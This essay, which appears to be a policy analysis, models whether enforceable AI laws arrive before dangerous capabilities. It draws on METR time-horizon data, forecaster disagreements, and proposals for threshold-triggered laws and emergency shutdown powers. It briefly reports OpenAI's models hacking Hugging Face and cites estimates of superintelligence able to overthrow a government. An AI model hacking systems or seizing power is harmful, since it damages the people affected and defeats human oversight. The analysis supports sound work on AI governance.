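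Models also do worse on work that is hard to score. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the results useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI at work. At an 80 percent success rate, the chart-based time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

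These are reasons to doubt that the growth carries over to all work, but a model doesn't need a long time horizon to be dangerous. It might only have to help someone with a task that a specialist could finish in an afternoon. The amount of harm also depends on who can use the model and what safeguards it has, which METR's chart doesn't cover.

### Forecasters who disagree, and change their minds

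Progress on software tasks matters more if it lets AI speed up AI research. METR spent three months studying this inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. However, the report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

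The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Two weeks later, Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, interviewed two people who disagreed about how soon this might happen. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the same chance above 50 percent.

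Paul Christiano argued in 2023 that voluntary policies would make effective regulation easier. He now gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated the pace of AI progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, thought this much too conservative, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. By contrast, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they later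 revised to about 75 percent.

### A race between the law and the capability

A simple model can compare the two timelines. Suppose an enforceable rule arrives at a constant rate *h* per year and the capability people fear arrives at a constant rate *k*. The mean waits are then 1/*h* and 1/*k* years, and the rule comes first with probability *h*/(*h* + *k*).

If the mean wait is six years for the rule and four for the capability, *h* is 1/6, *k* is 1/4 and the probability that the rule comes first is 40 percent. If both kinds of event kept recurring at these rates, there would be an average of two rules and three capabilities every 12 years, so two in five events would be rules.

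The record so far gives a rough basis for estimating that hardening takes six years. Counting from July 2023, California waited 29 months and the EU 36 months before they could issue fines, while Congress and Parliament have each waited 40 months without result. That is 145 months of waiting for two enforceable rules, or about six years per rule. If only a rule that can make a company hold back a model counts, California has also waited 40 months without result, and the total becomes 156 months for one rule, or 13 years. Both estimates depend on which legislatures one includes.

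The forecasts can supply the other input. If the rate is constant, Kokotajlo's probability of at least 50 percent before 2029 implies a mean wait of about three years or less, and Erdil's 20 percent implies a mean wait of about nine years. The table gives the chance that the rule comes first.

| Mean wait for the rule | Capability in 3 years | Capability in 4 years | Capability in 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
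| 2.5 years, close to California's | 55% | 62% | 78% |
| 6 years | 33% | 40% | 60% |
| 13 years | 19% | 24% | 41% |

The same calculation applies to the dispute over whether pledges speed up or delay rules. If a pledge shortens the mean wait for a rule from six years to five, the chance in the middle column rises from 40 to 44 percent. If it lengthens the wait to seven years, the chance falls to 36 percent. Moving from Kokotajlo's forecast to Erdil's changes the chance by 27 percentage points. A one-year change in the wait therefore matters less than how fast AI advances, although the pledge is the part that campaigners can influence.

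The ratchet strategy also has more than one step. Suppose a weak law takes 2.5 years on average and strengthening it takes another three, while a direct campaign for a strong law takes six. If the capability is four years away on average, both steps of the ratchet finish in time with probability 0.62 × 0.57, or 35 percent, against 40 percent for the direct campaign, even though the ratchet's average total of 5.5 years is shorter. The direct campaign can succeed early if a legislature suddenly has the votes, whereas the ratchet's second step has to wait for the first. However, the ratchet has a 62 percent chance of getting at least the weak law in place before the capability arrives.

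### Why the rates won't stay constant

A legislature's chance of passing a law varies from month to month. In July 2026, state senators in Massachusetts approved a clause under which independent evaluators would have to check the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The House version left it out, and negotiators from the two chambers have been working on a compromise since 30 July. If they don't finish by 5 January 2027, the bill dies and its supporters must start again (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Elections can also change a bill's chances, since new committee chairs in Congress could raise them sharply in January.

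Forecasts of the capability have moved just as abruptly. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the member of the AI Futures Project who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR's study of Anthropic, that they all expected one in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. With the wait for the rule held at six years, this change in forecasts alone would cut the chance of the rule coming first from about 36 percent to a little over 20 percent.

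A particular law may be meant to guard against a capability other than superhuman AI research. After the same study, Davidson (*Updates from METR report*, 2026) became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that this would lead to runaway progress. Shortages of computing power could still slow progress. Someone who mainly fears AI-assisted hacking may have less time than either forecast implies.

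### What an incident can and can't speed up

Supporters of the ratchet can answer that a serious incident would shorten the wait for law, as the discovery of Antarctic ozone loss did. If the mean wait is six years for a rule and four for the capability, the rule has a 40 percent chance of arriving first. Suppose an incident after one year cuts the remaining mean wait for the rule to two years. There is a 34 percent chance that the rule or the capability has arrived by then, and the rule comes first in 40 percent of those cases. It comes first in two-thirds of the rest, which raises its overall chance to 58 percent. If the incident comes after three years instead, the overall chance is only 48 percent, because the capability will often have arrived already.

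The two rates may also rise together, since more capable models cause more alarming incidents. If, after the first year, the mean wait for the capability also falls to two years, the rule's chance of hardening first is 47 percent, not much better than the original 40 percent.

California has shown how quickly legislators can respond. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. By November, state officials had recommended that the state set baseline safety standards, and in December lawmakers introduced bills that included a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026)). The bills came less than five months after the hack, but they still have to pass.

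Work done under a pledge could save time at this stage. Suppose that after an incident legislators need eight months to draft a law and another 12 to pass it and bring it into force. If companies' frameworks and tests cut the drafting to two months, the wait falls from 20 months to 14. At METR's pace, the time horizon would then grow about 15-fold during the wait instead of 47-fold. But legislators could get most of this advantage from a model law written by academics, and if the pledge had weakened support for legislation, the resulting delay could cancel out the six months saved.

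Seeking a strong law from the start is also slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and more than five years passed before it could fine developers of general-purpose models. In California, Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the weaker law he ended up with took effect 23 months later. Critics of the ratchet's delays therefore have to account for how long a strong law would take.

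The model also counts any enforceable rule as a success, however weak. SB 53 was in force during OpenAI's hack, yet state officials said it didn't require a report. If a rule has a 50 percent chance of being strong enough, the 40 percent chance of having one in time becomes a 20 percent chance of having one that works.

### Laws that wait for a threshold

Legislators could avoid some of the delay by passing a law now that takes effect only when AI reaches a stated level of ability. Karnofsky proposed voluntary commitments of this kind, and a statute could add a penalty. For example, if evaluators found that a model could carry out a major cyberattack unaided, the law could require the company to stop training it until a regulator approved the company's safeguards.

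Such a law should be easier to pass while the threshold is far off, because it costs companies little until then. It also gives officials time to hire staff and test procedures. New York's RAISE Act takes effect about a year after the governor signed it, and the EU could not fine these developers until 26 months after the AI Act's final approval. At METR's pace, the length of tasks AI can complete would double more than seven times in 26 months.

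The thresholds in SB 53 and the AI Act are amounts of computing power, which a company can easily measure. Thresholds based on a model's abilities are closer to what people fear, but much harder to measure.

In March, METR estimated the leading model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, models take about 13 months to go from the bottom of that range to the top. A law that took effect at 24 hours could therefore have applied many months too early or too late, and companies would have good grounds to contest the date in court. METR also needs at least one to two weeks for each evaluation, and its published chart covers only public models. Officials would need access to unreleased models, since otherwise a company could pass the threshold internally without anyone outside knowing.

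Proposals for emergency shutdown powers have a related gap. In November 2026, Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* examined three proposals from California and Congress, none of which had become law. It argued that a shutdown power is of little use unless the law specifies what evidence triggers it and who can act, and unless someone has tested the procedure.

California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, a bill from Attorney General Bonta and state senator Josh Becker, would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving developers can use for AI that improves itself. It would also require independent checks of monthly safety reports. The state's emergency office would adjust the limits every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). A quarter is slightly shorter than METR's doubling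 time, and officials could respond to new evidence without waiting for another statute.

A later legislature can still postpone a law before it takes effect, as the European Commission has proposed for part of the AI Act. Companies would have the most reason to lobby for a delay just before their models reached the threshold, when the law was about to cost them money.
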